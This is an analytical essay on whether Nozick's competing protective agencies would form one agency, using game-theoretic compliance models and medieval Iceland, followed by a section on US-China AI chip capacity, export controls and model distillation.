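Davidson compared federated agencies to telephone companies. When he wrote, a few places in the United States still had competing telephone companies that served the same area. Such companies can agree to connect their equipment so that their customers can call one another. Because they still compete on rates, service and technology, none of them can charge a monopoly price. Likewise, if Birch raises its fees, Tom can switch to Ash and still have access to the shared court.

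He also expected the agencies' areas to overlap in complicated ways. An agency would want clients in many places, so that an outlaw agency suddenly appearing in one place could not ruin it. Some agencies might protect only valuable gems, or only people of Italian ancestry. Davidson likened the appeals body they would share to a Better Business Bureau, an American association that handles complaints about firms.

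Price competition causes a problem later in Nozick's argument. The dominant association has to protect hermits to count as a minimal state, and this costs money. If Ash wins, it can add the cost to everyone's fees. In a federation, an agency that pays to protect hermits has to charge more than one that doesn't, so Davidson expected only a charity to do it. The court could order every member to pay a share, but it would then be regulating the members as well as settling their disputes.

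The telephone comparison works well for prices but badly for verdicts, because Ash and Birch have to agree on whether Tom pays for the barn, while two telephone companies never have to agree on what a caller said.

Rothbard thought agencies would reach this agreement in the ordinary course of business. Fighting is expensive and drives clients away, so they would arrange appeals in advance and sell the arrangement as part of their service. Nozick had allowed that agencies might agree without fighting, so the two do not really disagree about the timing. Rothbard objected mainly to Nozick's inference, marked by the word "thus", that the agreement creates a unified system. Every dispute has two parties, he argued, so it needs only one third party, and different disputes can have different third parties. He noted that the United States had over 23,000 professional arbitrators and saw no need for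 a supreme court above them.

But some disputes have more than two parties. Suppose the fire in Ruth's barn started with a lamp that Tom had bought from Nell, a client of a third agency, Cedar. The arbitrator for Ash and Birch finds that the lamp was faulty, so Tom owes nothing and Ruth should claim from Nell. The arbitrator for Ash and Cedar finds that the lamp was fine and Tom was careless, so Nell owes nothing either. Ruth gets no money, although both arbitrators think someone should compensate her. A single court could hear all three parties at once, which gives agencies a practical reason to want one. Clients would notice this difference between Nozick's federation and Rothbard's market.

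Rothbard also accused Nozick of begging the question. If any agreement to settle disputes peacefully turns the agencies into one agency, they can't keep the peace without moving towards a state, but only because of how Nozick defined the words. Rothbard credited Roy Childs's *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977) with the comparison that one might as well lump all food growers together and say they have a monopoly of food.

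The charge of begging the question seems fair against the version with rules alone. The comparison with food is weaker, because farmers can sell carrots without agreeing on anything, while two conflicting verdicts about one barn can't both take effect. Rothbard's own market also needs some agreement, since all his agencies accept a basic code against invading people's bodies or property, and any agency that breaks it is an outlaw. Somebody has to decide whether an agency has broken the code. If the other agencies decide together, they are doing much of what Nozick expected of a federation.

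In reply to this kind of argument, Long distinguishes a shared standard from a shared organisation. Credit cards all have the same shape because they have to fit the same machines, but many companies issue them. He considers a field competitive if new firms may enter it at any time, even if none has yet. On this view, agencies under common rules are not a monopoly as long as they let newcomers in.

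In *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, the philosopher John T. Sanders considered three agencies, each of which could defeat one rival but would lose to the other. One agency might make a different deal with each of the other two, and Sanders saw no reason to call the result a single judicial system. Ten agencies that deal in pairs would need 45 treaties, each possibly with its own arbitrators and rules. Sanders doubted that such a network would have a common policy towards outsiders.

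That doubt matters because Nozick wrote that an organisation is a state only if it announces that it will do its best to punish everyone it finds using force without its permission. A network with no common policy can't announce this. Sanders argued that even a single dominant agency can't rightfully do so. Nozick agreed that the agency has no business interfering if two hermits both accept a coin toss to settle a quarrel. Punishing them would violate their rights, but if the agency leaves them alone, it fails the condition. Nozick later weakened the condition to cover a monopoly that exists only in fact, and sometimes called the result "a statelike entity". A federation is therefore a state only if one accepts both this weaker condition and a loose sense of "one agency".

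### Could a state arise, or would it?

Sanders conceded that his point about separate deals does little damage to Nozick's argument if Nozick wanted only to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Two libertarian writers disagreed about whether this was all he wanted. The legal scholar Randy Barnett, in Cato Unbound's *Misunderstanding Nozick* (2008), wrote that Nozick neither predicted that a dominant agency would emerge nor described a mechanism for it. Julian Sanchez, in *Understanding Nozick Perfectly Well, Thank You* (2008), called this "just plain wrong". He pointed to the declining spiral and the payoff tables for joining an agency, which would be odd to include in an argument only about what is permissible.

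Barnett then conceded that Sanchez might be right about the text, but quoted Childs's view that the federal outcome is not really like a state. Sanchez answered that Childs would have had nothing to attack unless Nozick had claimed that every outcome leads to a state.

Sanchez has the better reading, since Nozick wrote that the rational actions of self-interested people "will lead to" dominant agencies. But Barnett seems right about what justifying the state requires. As a reader of Sanchez's post pointed out, Nozick wrote that a theory on which the state arises inevitably, as ageing does, would not justify it. The justification needs only one rightful route to a dominant agency, and outright victory by Ash might provide it. Nozick's prediction, however, is false if a federation is really several agencies, because anarchy can then lead to something that is not a state.

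### Four tests of a single agency

A single firm combines several features, and a federation can have some of them without the others. The table lists these features separately for a territorial monopoly, such as Ash inside its own border, for a federation with a standing court, and for a bare arbitration treaty, under which Ash and Birch pick an arbitrator for each dispute and share nothing else. It assumes that the agencies obey the rulings.

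| | Territorial monopoly | Federation with one court | Bare arbitration treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word? | The agency | The court if members disagree, otherwise the members | The arbitrator for that dispute |
| Who enforces it? | The agency's guards | The members' guards | Each agency's guards |
| Who can be shut out? | Any rival inside the border | Any agency that the members or the court refuse | An agency that every other agency refuses separately |
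| Can clients switch? | Only by moving | Between members, but not away from the court | Between agencies, and perhaps to other arbitrators |

Finality is a matter of degree in every legal system. Long points out that after the US Supreme Court strikes down a law, Congress can start the process of amending the Constitution. He adds that President Andrew Jackson went ahead with the removal policy known as the Trail of Tears after the court had ruled against it. Clients need a fairly reliable way to end disputes, and arbitrators might provide this as well as a court does. But a standing court can also keep its rulings consistent, as in the case of the lamp, and the members will probably come to treat those rulings as law.

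A federation differs most from a single agency in how it enforces judgments. Nozick thought that people take their disputes to the state's courts rather than, say, religious ones mainly because only the state can enforce a judgment against someone who rejects it. The court that Ash and Birch set up has no guards, so if it rules for Ruth, Birch has to collect the money from Tom, its own client, or let Ash collect it. If Ash had defeated Birch instead, it would both judge the case and collect the money.

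Whether a new agency can enter the market depends on who may judge its procedures. In an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, the philosopher Eric Mack explains that the dominant association may inspect a rival's procedures and forbid those it finds too risky. He thinks this makes the rival a dependent affiliate, and that the association will probably use the power to its own economic advantage. In a federation, the members hold this power jointly, and Sanchez expected them to behave as a cartel.

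Under a bare treaty, no single agency can shut a new one out of the whole town. Suppose a new agency, Elm, opens and Ash refuses to deal with it. If Birch serves half the town and agrees to arbitrate with Elm, an Elm policy works in about half of its holder's disputes. If Ash and Birch are a federation and the federation refuses to deal with Elm, the policy works in hardly any.

### What it costs to leave

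A government loses a taxpayer only when they move to another country, whereas Long expected changing agencies to be "as easy as switching long distance service". A client of a federation can do either, but moving is much harder.

Suppose moving would cost Tom 600, changing agencies would cost him 10 in paperwork, and he expects to live in the area for another ten years. If Ash has a territorial monopoly, it can charge him up to 60 a year more than the agency across the border does before he gains by moving. If Birch belongs to a federation, it can charge him only about 1 a year more than another member does before he gains by switching.

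But suppose also that every member charges its clients 20 a year for the court, although the court could do its work for 5. Tom pays the extra 15 whichever member he joins. He could avoid it only by moving out of the federation's area, but moving would cost him 600 and save him 150, so he stays. Under a bare treaty he could look for an agency that uses cheaper arbitrators, as long as his neighbours' agencies accept them.

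The same applies to law. If Tom dislikes Ash's rule about lame horses, he can stay with Birch, at least for disputes that Birch decides, but switching between members won't change how the court handles arson.

For its clients, a federation is one agency in matters the court controls and several in everything else. A court that only rules on disputed cases leaves the member agencies a lot to compete over. If the court also decides which agencies may operate and what they must pay for hermits, Nozick is about right to call them essentially one agency, even though Ruth and Tom can still choose between them.

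### The central authority in chapter 10

Nozick returned to the problem near the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he described a "framework for utopia." Under it, people may found any kind of community they like, including a communist one, and nobody has to join or stay. He considered this framework equivalent to the minimal state. It might have a central authority, possibly a protective association, mainly to prevent communities from invading one another. The authority would also settle conflicts that the communities could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave.

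Such an authority is stronger than the court that Ash and Birch set up. It must be able to stop an invasion, so it presumably needs its own guards or firm command of other people's guards. An association like this is much easier to describe as a single agency, because it can enforce its judgments as well as make them.

Nozick saw that even the right to leave would need complicated rules. A community may have paid for someone's education on the understanding that she would use her skills there, or it may want to punish her for an offence before she goes. Birch could raise similar objections if Tom joined Ash in the middle of a case.

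Nozick also thought it is harsher to tell people to leave a community they dislike than to tell them not to join it, because members already have friends and roots there. His remedy was a contract requiring the community to compensate its members if it departs from an agreed structure. Members could use the money to leave. A Birch policy could promise Tom similar compensation if Birch ever changed courts.

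He did not try to work out how people should control the central authority. He called the problem difficult and important, but said he had nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations, confederations, and checks and balances. He also did not want to fix the authority's form permanently. In a footnote he suggested that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from one another, though always under some common framework.

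This leaves a large gap in his account of federation. Mack notes that Nozick's minimal state is a business with stockholders and a chief executive but no constitution or division of powers. A federation of agencies has a rough division of powers, because Ash and Birch each command their own guards. It would lose this protection if the court acquired enough guards to do what the central authority does in chapter 10.

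Nozick added that what people conclude about such controls will affect which protective agencies they choose. If Ash wanted a stronger court and Birch a weaker one, Tom would have some influence, because he could join the agency he agreed with. Switching would not help him if both agencies wanted the same court.

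## Why would agencies obey a court that cannot force them?

The court that Ash and Birch share has no guards, so Birch can refuse to pay for Ruth's barn. But Birch will have other disputes with Ash next year, and it may not want to settle all of those by fighting.

### What Birch loses by refusing

Economists analyse this as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same kind of choice repeatedly and can respond to what the other did last time. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political theorist Michael Taylor examines when cooperation can last in such games if each side cooperates only as long as the other does. A simple version of the game is enough for Ash and Birch.

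Let g be what Birch gains, once, by defying a ruling. Let v be what a year of peace with Ash is worth to Birch. Let d be the weight that Birch gives next year compared with this one, so that with a d of 0.9, a gain of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now. Suppose that if Birch defies the court, Ash never accepts another of its rulings. Birch then loses v in every future year, and the present value of that loss is

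dv + d²v + d³v + … = d/(1 − d) × v

So Birch obeys if

g ≤ d/(1 − d) × v

Suppose the barn costs 5 and a year of peace is worth 1. Future peace is then worth d/(1 − d), which is at least 5 only if d is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If Birch's d is 0.9, future peace is worth 9 to it, so it pays the 5. If Birch is nearly bankrupt and its d is only 0.5, future peace is worth 1, so it keeps the 5.

Now suppose d is still 0.9, but there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the relationship ends because one agency becomes dominant and no longer needs the court. Next year's peace counts only if the relationship lasts until then, so its weight falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Future peace is worth 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, which is less than 5. Birch therefore defies the court, even though the barn costs the same as before and neither agency is dominant yet.

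| Yearly chance that one agency becomes dominant | Largest loss Birch will accept from a ruling (d = 0.9, v = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 4.3 |
| 20% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.8 |

For the barn, the break-even chance is about 7.4 per cent a year. Federation therefore depends on how evenly matched the agencies are now and how evenly matched they expect to be in future. If Birch thinks the chance is 10 per cent when it is really 5, Birch will defy a court that could have lasted.

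The same calculation applies to an agency that expects to win. If Ash thinks it will probably be dominant in a few years, it has fewer years of peace with Birch to lose, so it becomes less willing to accept an expensive ruling. It has even less reason to obey if it would spend the money it keeps on guards who help it become dominant sooner.

This calculation is greatly simplified. Real rulings vary in size, so an agency might pay for barns for years and then defy the court over a larger ruling for a burned warehouse. The calculation also treats Birch as one person, but a manager who retires next spring may care less about the future than the owners do. And it assumes that both agencies can tell when one of them has defied the court. In the case of the lame horse, each could have accused the other of breaking the rules of jurisdiction.

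Permanent punishment is also unrealistic, because Ash wants peace too and will be tempted to make up with Birch. If Ash instead breaks off relations for a fixed period, and there is no risk of dominance, the break has to last eight years before Birch's loss exceeds 5. Ash would also go without peace for those years, so Birch might reasonably doubt the threat.

Even when the condition holds, the agencies may not obey the court. If Birch expects Ash to ignore the court whatever happens, Birch gains nothing by obeying, and both can keep ignoring it for as long as they could have kept obeying it.

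### If Ash will fight for the ruling

So far Ash has let Birch keep the money and retaliated later. Ash might instead send its men straight to Tom's house. *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, by the economists Tyler Cowen and Daniel Sutter (2005), models this kind of confrontation as one in which each agency can press its client's case or back down. Each does best if it presses and the other backs down, and both do worst if both press, because a fight costs more than the case is worth.

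Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which Birch backs down and one in which Ash does. The court's ruling can settle which one happens. If everyone expects the winner in court to press, the loser does best to back down, even if the two agencies never meet again. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Traffic lights work similarly. Most drivers would stop at a red light on a busy road even without police, because the cross traffic has a green light.

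This gives Birch a reason to obey however little it cares about the future, but the reason depends on the cost of fighting and on who would win. Suppose a fight over the 5 would cost Birch 3 and it has an even chance of winning. It would lose 0.5 on average by fighting, so it backs down. If Birch grows strong enough to win four fights out of five, it would gain 1 on average by fighting, so it no longer has this reason to obey.

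Cowen and Sutter also point out that the agencies can keep ignoring the arbitrator, since both original outcomes remain stable. Repetition can even make this more likely, because an agency that expects a hundred disputes has more to gain from an early fight that teaches its rival to back down. An agency that regularly backs down will also lose customers, which starts Nozick's declining spiral. So repeated dealings help the court only if the agencies already expect one another to follow its rulings.

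### Contracts signed before the fire

In *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996), David Friedman, an economist who favours replacing the state with private firms, expected agencies to deal with these problems before any dispute arose. He thought any two agencies whose clients were likely to clash would agree on a private court and the law it would apply. An agency might also write into its policies that it need not defend clients against legitimate punishment for crimes they had actually committed.

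A clause like this reduces what Birch gains by defying the court. Without it, Birch has to break its promise to either Ash or Tom, and its other clients may leave if they see Birch abandon Tom. The clause ends Birch's duty to protect Tom once the court has ruled against him, and clients who dislike the clause have already gone elsewhere.

A deposit would further reduce the gain from defiance. Suppose Birch has deposited 1 with a third party and would lose it by defying a ruling. Birch's net gain from keeping the price of the barn is then 4, which is less than 4.3, so it obeys despite the 10 per cent risk of dominance. But the agencies would have to trust whoever held the deposits, and might need a court to settle disputes with the holder.

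Friedman cited insurance companies as evidence that frequent opponents settle peacefully. They face one another repeatedly in accident claims and can either settle cheaply or go to court at great expense. In one of the injury-claim studies he cited, fewer than 10 per cent of malpractice claims went to trial, and in another only about 1 per cent of bodily injury cases reached a verdict. The studies did not separate out claims between two insurers, but he guessed that these would settle even more often. This is decent evidence that repeat opponents avoid expensive fights, but much weaker evidence that they would obey a court that cannot enforce its rulings, because an insurer that refuses to settle will face a state court that can make it pay.

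Ranchers in Shasta County, California, are a closer comparison, since they rarely use courts in disputes with neighbours. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied them, and Friedman summarised his findings. A rancher whose cattle stray is supposed to apologise, fetch them and make up for any serious damage. If he keeps letting them stray, his neighbours spread the word about him. If that fails, they may haul the animals far away so that retrieving them is a nuisance, and in extreme cases they may injure the animals. The punishments escalate, and the early ones take the neighbours little effort, so threats to use them are easy to believe.

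Ash could do something similar, for example by refusing to share witnesses with Birch before it refuses to accept the court. But Ellickson thought that good norms tended to develop in close-knit groups, and two large agencies with thousands of clients may be more like companies than neighbours. The gains from defying the court could also be much larger than the damage from some trampled grass.

Friedman admitted that the terms of an advance contract would reflect what each agency could threaten to do without one. He compared the bargaining to talks between a union and an employer, or between neighbouring countries. But he expected the terms to change little afterwards. He wrote that national boundaries do not move half a mile whenever one nation becomes a little richer or more powerful. Other agencies would also resist attempts to reopen old agreements, because they would not want constant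 renegotiation or the violence that follows when talks fail.

This differs from Boulding's model, in which every change in strength moves the border. Friedman is probably right about small changes, since any new terms would be open to challenge the next time someone gained a few guards. If so, modest growth by Ash need not make Birch think dominance much more likely. Terms agreed between equals seem less likely to survive once Ash has grown to three times Birch's size.

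### Shunning an outlaw

Other agencies may help Ash punish Birch. Suppose Birch is also at peace with a third agency, Cedar, which will break with any agency that defies the court. If that peace is worth another 1 a year to Birch, Birch would lose 2 a year by defying the court. Even with a 10 per cent risk of dominance, that loss is worth about 8.5 today, so Birch pays for the barn.

However, Cedar would lose its own peace with Birch, which is one reason to share Nozick's doubt that boycotts would have much effect. In *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993), the economist Bryan Caplan distinguished self-interested boycotts from altruistic ones. People avoid a known thief for their own sake, but someone who refuses to trade with an uncharitable person gives up a good customer, and will probably do so only under pressure or out of strong conviction.

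Caplan put boycotts of outlaws in the self-interested group, because anyone who deals with an outlaw is likely to get hurt. This seems right for an agency that attacks everyone. Birch is a harder case if it has defied one ruling in Ash's favour but has always treated Cedar fairly. Cedar might take the defiance as a warning about how Birch will behave later, or it might decide that the dispute over the barn concerns only Ash.

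Birch could also bribe Cedar to stay. Cowen and Sutter describe a similar problem among medieval merchants, drawing on work by the economists Avner Greif and Paul Milgrom and the political scientist Barry Weingast. When merchants boycotted a city whose prince had seized someone's goods, the city's trade shrank and each remaining merchant became more valuable to it. The prince then had good reason to treat a few merchants well, which gave a few good reason to return. Merchant guilds kept boycotts going by threatening to expel members who broke them.

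The members of a federation can also use force together. Friedman did not think they would need to often. As Cowen reports his view, an agency that settles its conflicts by violence will go out of business. Cowen (1994), in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, was less sure that competition would be enough. An agency might attract plenty of business by promising never to hand over guilty clients, so he thought the others would have to threaten it or cut it off completely.

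Joint force has the same weakness as a boycott, because each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. Even good organisation can't help if Birch becomes stronger than Ash and Cedar combined. They then cannot force it to obey the court, and the federation lasts only as long as Birch finds the court useful.

### The same threat against newcomers

If all the other agencies refuse to deal with an outlaw agency, they can ruin it. They may also be able to use the same boycott against a competitor that has done nothing wrong, such as a newcomer with lower prices. *Law as a Public Good* (Cowen, 1992) argues on these grounds that private protection could lead back to a state.

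Suppose the court's members agree to have nothing to do with the new agency, Elm, but Ash could make a one-time profit of 5 by arbitrating with Elm anyway. If the others would expel Ash for this, Ash faces the same choice as Birch did over the barn, because the compliance condition depends only on the gain from disobeying, the yearly value of membership, and the weight on the future. So an agency that will give up 5 to obey a fair ruling will also give up 5 to obey an order to shut Elm out.

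The other members are less willing to enforce the order than the ruling. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, argue that Cowen failed to distinguish self-enforcing arrangements, such as arbitration, from those that are not self-enforcing. Cedar avoids an agency that ignores rulings because that agency is dangerous to Cedar. But Ash is not dangerous to Cedar merely because it deals with Elm. If Cedar helps to expel Ash, it gives up a good partner, and most of the benefit goes to the other members.

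Cowen and Sutter accepted that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but they thought the difference was small. Agencies that share an arbitration system must decide who belongs to it, who may judge, which rules apply, and when to expel a member. With that much organisation, they can also vote to keep Elm out and tell members to stand firm in every dispute with its clients. They could even offer Elm arbitration before a judge told to favour the members, which Elm might accept because the alternative is constant conflict.

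They also explained why a member might not want to break ranks. In an ordinary price cartel, a firm that secretly cuts its prices gains customers. But if Ash backs down whenever it meets Elm, Ash's clients may leave for a member that doesn't. The members can also detect cheating by watching the arbitrators, who would lose their work by taking cases that involve Elm.

Caplan and Stringham's argument is stronger on prices. Cowen and Sutter conceded that every member would still like to undercut the rest, that expelling members is costly, and that several might leave at once. Whether expulsion works probably depends largely on the agency's size. If Elm has a twentieth of the town, the members can shut it out cheaply. But if Ash has half the town and wants to deal with Elm, expelling Ash would mean conflict in a large share of everyone's disputes, and the others would probably back down.

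Having many agencies would not clearly solve the problem. Cowen argued in the *Rejoinder* that if there are too many agencies to organise collusion, there are also too many to organise the punishment of renegades. He added that the relevant number is that of independent final courts, which could be small even with hundreds of agencies. The self-interested boycott partly answers the first point because it needs little organisation, but it is unreliable against an agency that defies the court only occasionally.

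In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaws would lose customers without much coordination against them, and with Caplan that ordinary legal business might require little collusion. But he considered collusion a serious concern and proposed private law under antitrust regulation. The regulator would presumably have to be strong enough to overrule the agencies, which would mean giving up on a federation with no power above it.

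A federation faces a difficulty because shutting out newcomers can also make it more stable. Suppose that keeping Elm out raises the value of membership from 1 to 1.2 a year. Even with a 10 per cent yearly risk of dominance, future membership is then worth about 5.1, and Birch will pay for the barn again. A federation close to breaking up therefore has an extra reason to exclude competitors, and its clients might even accept this to keep the peace.

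Cowen and Sutter suggested that if two thirds of the members can expel the rest, they can also make a dissenting agency change its laws. Their example is an agency that lets its clients use drugs while all the others prohibit them. The members might later impose taxes, which would end price competition because people would have to pay whether they wanted the service or not. Cowen and Sutter called this last step speculative, but if it happened, the federation would have become the single power it was supposed to replace because its members cooperated well. Until then, whether the federation counts as one agency matters less to its clients than whether they can still turn to someone outside it.

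### Medieval Iceland

Iceland had shared courts without a government to enforce their verdicts for about three centuries. *From Charismatic Power to State Power* (Jakobsson, 2016) describes the country in the eleventh century as having no executive power or territorial authority, but a common legal system and a parliament where an official recited the law. Local chieftains (*goðar*) appointed the judges, and the winner of a case had to enforce the verdict himself or find someone who would. A farmer could choose his chieftain, usually within his own quarter of the country, and could leave him at a set time by publicly declaring it. Followers of different chieftains could therefore live side by side, much like the clients in Nozick's federation. Many farmers had friends or relatives on both sides of a quarrel between chieftains, and they often tried to mediate.

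The farmers' freedom to switch chieftains was more limited than this suggests. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, warns against treating medieval Iceland as a free market in protection. In the early twelfth century, only about 4,560 farmers had full rights, out of a population of roughly 60,000. Labourers and other household members came under their master's chieftain, and tenants whose landlord was a chieftain were under strong economic pressure to follow him. So chieftains had to compete for some followers but could keep many others without offering them much.

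Chieftaincies were private property that people could sell, give away or inherit, and by the early thirteenth century a few families held most of them. The leading chieftains now controlled territories, and each tried to become ruler of the whole country. Geloso and Leeson (2020) note in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?* that inequality of wealth seems to have risen only in the last years of this system, although Gogłoza cites archaeological evidence of marked differences from the start. The compliance condition offers one explanation for the breakdown, since chieftains who expected someone to take over soon had less reason to honour a ruling against them. But the growth of the Church had also strengthened some families at the expense of others, and the king of Norway was recruiting chieftains. None of the chieftains won, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the king's rule.

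## Are the United States and China forming separate AI spheres?

Distance weakens a protective agency, but it hardly affects an AI model, which can be sent as a file. Someone in Chicago can query a server in Hangzhou and get an answer in seconds, or download the model and run it at home, where it works as well as it does in China. If the United States and China are forming separate AI spheres, something other than distance must make each country weaker in the other's territory.

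### What plays the part of distance

The barrier between American and Chinese AI is mostly legal. An American chip computes as fast in Shanghai as in Texas, but the seller needs a licence to send it to China, and either government can stop the next shipment. In Boulding's model, strength declines gradually with distance, whereas in AI nearly all of the loss occurs at the border.

Suppose American developers have a strength of 10 at home, Chinese developers have 8, and each side loses 3 when it operates under the other's laws, regardless of physical distance. The Americans then have a strength of 7 in China, so Chinese developers keep their home market. If the loss falls to 1, the Americans have 9 and win that market.

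Governments choose this loss and can change it in a week, unlike a loss caused by a mountain range. It also varies by product, and is large for advanced chips, which are bulky, countable and come from few factories, but close to zero for a model that its developer has published. So there could be a firm border in hardware and hardly any in software. Nozick's agencies sold only one service, so their borders could not differ by product.

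### Chips, data centres and electricity

The two sides are furthest apart in hardware. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the size of one of China's largest AI data centres, which the Chinese company Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the site's cooling units, then calculated how much heat these could remove and so how much power the computers could draw. They inferred which chips were probably inside from Huawei's estimated chip sales, assuming four months between a chip's sale and its use.

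The Horinger data centre is estimated to have about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. The usual unit for such comparisons is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and a 910C does about 0.76 times as much work. Horinger therefore has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about an eighth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which equals the top of the current range.

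Comparing two sites is a crude way to compare two countries, since China might spread its chips across more, smaller sites. But Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs and found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. They also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together, those chips equal about 690,000 H100s, or only about three fifths of the computing power of Colossus 2. China's total is higher because it also has other chips, including Nvidia's.

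China is not short of electricity or land. 闫 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*, that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in under two years. In August the Chinese company Envision opened a campus in the region with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. According to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), Envision claims that the campus can produce more model output than any other AI data centre in the world. This claim is hard to reconcile with Cottier and Bye's search, and planned power is weak evidence of how many chips are in place.

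Chips are the main constraint, in large part because of the memory inside them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which together give it roughly 200 times the output. The projected figures for 2028 are 11 times the memory and 9 times the computing per gigabyte, or roughly 100 times the output.

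Chinese developers are nevertheless moving to Chinese chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the plan. If the plan goes ahead, American chip licences will matter less to DeepSeek, though it will have fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals.

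### American controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, later tightened the rules, and then loosened them. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, and in January 2026 officials started reviewing applications one by one. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

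On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. Kress gave no reason for the halt. The government had issued new export rules the day before, and Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the previous week.

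These sales are large compared with what China can build for itself. If a chip costs $30,000, which is only a guess, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so one quarter's sales would match the computing power of all of Horinger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A change in American licensing can therefore shift the balance faster than Huawei can by building.

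People who want to keep China behind in AI disagree about whether to sell it American chips. Sales make Chinese developers stronger but keep them dependent on an American supplier. If the United States refuses to sell, those developers are weaker, but they have a strong reason to help Huawei improve its own chips. American export controls, which are meant to keep China behind, are therefore also part of the reason the two countries are forming separate AI spheres.

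The United States is also trying to extend its own sphere. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* describes the aim as "establishing global dominance through technology exports", and a July 2025 executive order set up a programme to promote packages of American chips, models and services abroad. In October 2026, the government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this order discriminatory and an abuse of the idea of national security.

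### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing catalogue. It would ban the export of some and require permission for others. The banned group would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

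*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article for a Chinese magazine, gives the numerical thresholds for the restricted group. A model's core technology falls under the controls if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Under the last test, a model can become restricted by doing well on a ranking, and stop being restricted because foreign rivals overtake it.

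The controls apply to transfers of ownership, licences to use the technology abroad, and installing an unpublished model on foreign servers. They do not apply to technology that is already public, or to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Three Chinese models exceed the size threshold, but two of them, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, have open versions that anyone can download. Only the third, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, would be fully covered. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is below the size threshold but in the top ten, is exempt because DeepSeek has published it.

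So the draft would not affect most of today's traffic. It would give Beijing more say over the next generation, because open-source exports would still need a licence, though under a simplified procedure. Chinese officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies must already register certain transfers while the government prepares the final rules. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports the official position that the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country.

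The case of Manus, a start-up that made a popular AI agent, suggests that Beijing means to use such powers. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and that December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal, and by August Manus was independent again. Nozick's clients could move or change agencies when they liked, but China still claimed authority over Manus when it tried to do both.

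### What gets across

Some American technology reaches China without anyone's permission. A developer can send a strong model many thousands of questions, collect the answers, and train a weaker model to imitate them. This method, called distillation, transfers some of the stronger model's skill but not its weights (the file of learned numbers). In a joint report, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite federal findings that major Chinese developers did this through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

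The chairmen call the result "stolen intelligence". China's commerce ministry replied to similar American accusations in October by crediting Chinese companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, but both explanations could be partly right, since an imitator still needs a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it.

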